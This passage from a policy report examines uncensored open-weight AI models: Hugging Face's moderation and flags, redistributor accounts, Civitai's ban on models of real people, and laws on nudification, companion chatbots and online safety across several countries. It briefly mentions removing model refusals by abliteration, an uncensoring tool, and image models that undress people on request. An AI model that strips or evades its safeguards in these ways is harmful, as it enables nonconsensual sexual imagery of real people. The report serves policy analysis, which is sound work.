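Hugging Face could make uncensored models harder to find. Lin and colleagues report that it had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598 models they found (16.52%) as violating its content policy. The flag is a label reading "not for all audiences", and Hugging Face shows users how to add it to a repository themselves, so the low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that moderators missed the rest. Visitors to a labelled page see a warning but can still reach the model by clicking "View Content". The percentage also depends on Lin and colleagues' broad definition of which models to count. Their list includes Mistral's ordinary base model, and there is no obvious reason to put an adult warning on it.

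Hugging Face mostly acts on reports from users instead of checking models when they are uploaded, and it has left up material that its rules forbid. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities. The company changed its terms under pressure from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face content policy*, before uploading anything, people must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to make child abuse or pro-terror material.

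The company has more control over models that run on its own computers. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Spaces, small apps that people can use on the site without downloading anything, and found signs of output checks in 3% of them. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models it tried undressed an AI-generated person on request. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise someone. Bouchaud and Semenzin, who wrote the full report, caution that they relied partly on a model's judgments and did not cover private Spaces. AI Forensics later built a prototype that detects such apps automatically, so technical difficulty does not explain the lack of checks. All this evidence concerns images. A similar test for sexual text about real people would have to recognise who is real.

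### Acting on the accounts that make the copies

Downloadable models are harder to withdraw. The Hugging Face account Triangle104, which had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, is gone along with its files, but *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by 10a Labs, says that copies persist elsewhere. The paper doesn't say who removed the account or why, so the case is poor evidence of how Hugging Face enforces its rules.

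Three accounts, including Triangle104, made 52% of the copies, so 10a Labs points out that action against a few redistributors would have more effect than similar action against the more than 1,000 producers. Without those three accounts' copies, the total would fall from 8,164 to 3,959. That would still leave more than one copy per original on average, since there are 3,471 originals, although some less popular models might lose their only compressed version. Anyone could then make another, and Hugging Face itself offers a free compression service.

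The effect on lawful users depends on what the host removes. One of the three accounts has compressed more than 26,000 models, of which 364 are uncensored. Closing that account would remove about 70 ordinary models for every uncensored one. Deleting only the 364 would leave the ordinary models available but still affect novelists, security testers and adults who want erotica. Lin and colleagues judged that most of the 229 applications they examined had benign purposes.

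Deleting these copies would therefore reduce convenience more than availability. Convenience matters because developers seem to choose the uncensored models that are easiest to install, and casual users probably do too. But the people most likely to cause serious harm are also the most likely to put up with an extra step. A host could do more good by removing models built to make sexual images of children or of particular people, since this would affect hardly any lawful use.

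In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded some of them again on Hugging Face. Going by that headline, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared there. Others may have moved to sites that nobody checked, but they did not all move to Hugging Face. Civitai's ban also covered a narrow category, and hosts that tried to remove all uncensored models would meet organised resistance, since Weidmann is already preparing to keep the uncensoring tool available if they do.

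Licences offer another way to act against commercial services. Lin and colleagues studied 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. About a quarter of the models had licences that barred commercial use, and 25 of the websites were breaking those licences. The owners of those models could object, but many uncensored models have licences that permit any use.

### What the laws cover

Most of the laws and bills regulate companies that offer a service, and most concern sexual content.

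| Law or bill | Status | Which of the three kinds it covers | Does it reach a model on a private computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's nudification ban | A court suspended it on 2 October 2026 | Sexual: realistic images of real people | Not the user; possibly whoever supplied the software |
| California's law on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Sexual: mainly explicit images shown to minors | No |
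| Britain's Online Safety Act | In force | Sexual: pornography other than text, and illegal material | No |
| The EU's AI Act | In force, applied in stages | None of them specifically | No, it exempts personal use |
| Australia's online safety codes and standards | In force | Sexual: minors' access to pornography, and child abuse material | Not the user, but they cover the site that offers the download |
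| Canada's Bill C-34 | Introduced in June 2026 | Sexual: child abuse material and intimate images without consent. Conspiracy: material that foments hatred | No |
| Bans on essay-writing services in England, Ireland and Australia | In force | Cheating: mainly commercial services | No |

### Minnesota and xAI

Minnesota's ban on deepfake nudes makes companies liable for what their users create. Website operators, software developers and others may not let people make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show. Each violation can cost a company $500,000, and victims can also sue, according to Instinct Magazine's *Elon Musk's AI Company Says Minnesota's Deepfake Nude Law Goes Too Far* (2026).

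xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It accepts that the state may act against nude images made without consent, but argues that this law is broad enough to restrict lawful expression too. It says that Grok already has strict protections, and it has begun suing users whom it accuses of evading them.

The courts have not yet answered the free speech question in xAI's lawsuit over Minnesota's nudification ban. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. A federal appeals court then suspended the ban while the case continues, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according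 to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, says MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). People who wanted to edit ordinary pictures might have lost those features too. The maker of a downloadable model has no equivalent switch, because nobody can turn off copies in one state.

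### Age checks and companion chatbots

California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, but its reminders go to users of all ages. Neither law stops adults from having erotic conversations with a chatbot.

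Britain's age-check rules exempt text-only pornography, so they do not cover most of what a companion chatbot produces. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, some of which the Online Safety Act did not cover. That change would not affect erotica about adults, which is legal.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, but it places few duties on anyone who removes a model's refusals. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, those who modify a general-purpose model generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Removing refusals by abliteration takes a tiny fraction of that. A non-binding European Parliament resolution calls for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

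Australia's rules go furthest. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) requires high-impact generative AI services to assess the risk they pose. A service that exists mainly to produce pornography automatically falls into the top risk tier. Australia also regulates "model distribution platforms" such as Hugging Face. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) lists their possible duties, which include giving users a way to report problems and having systems to deter people from storing or sharing child abuse material. Under these rules, people can still download an uncensored model that writes adult fiction.

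### Regulating the product

Canada's Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission and set safety duties specifically for consumer chatbots. It would regulate the product people use, including its filters and instructions. Steel and colleagues favour this approach because a company can improve any of these without retraining the model. The bill would also cover a website that runs an uncensored model for Canadian customers, if the commission could make a foreign operator comply. It would not cover someone who runs a model at home, because there is no operator to regulate.

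The bill would cover a conspiracy theory only where it foments hatred or incites violence. Other countries have narrow laws, such as those making Holocaust denial a crime in Germany and France. None of the measures in the table would stop a chatbot from arguing that the Moon landings were staged.

The only bans aimed at cheating are those on essay-writing services. Legislators wrote them with human ghostwriters in mind, and the bans punish the supplier instead of the student. They might cover a site that sells AI-written coursework, but applying them to a general chatbot is much harder because its supplier can't tell which essays students will hand in.

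### The private computer

Criminal law can apply to material on a private computer when the material itself is illegal. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries however the owner made them, and Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, also included an offence of possessing an AI tool designed to make them. The police still have to find out, and a model that runs offline sends nothing to a company that might report the crime.
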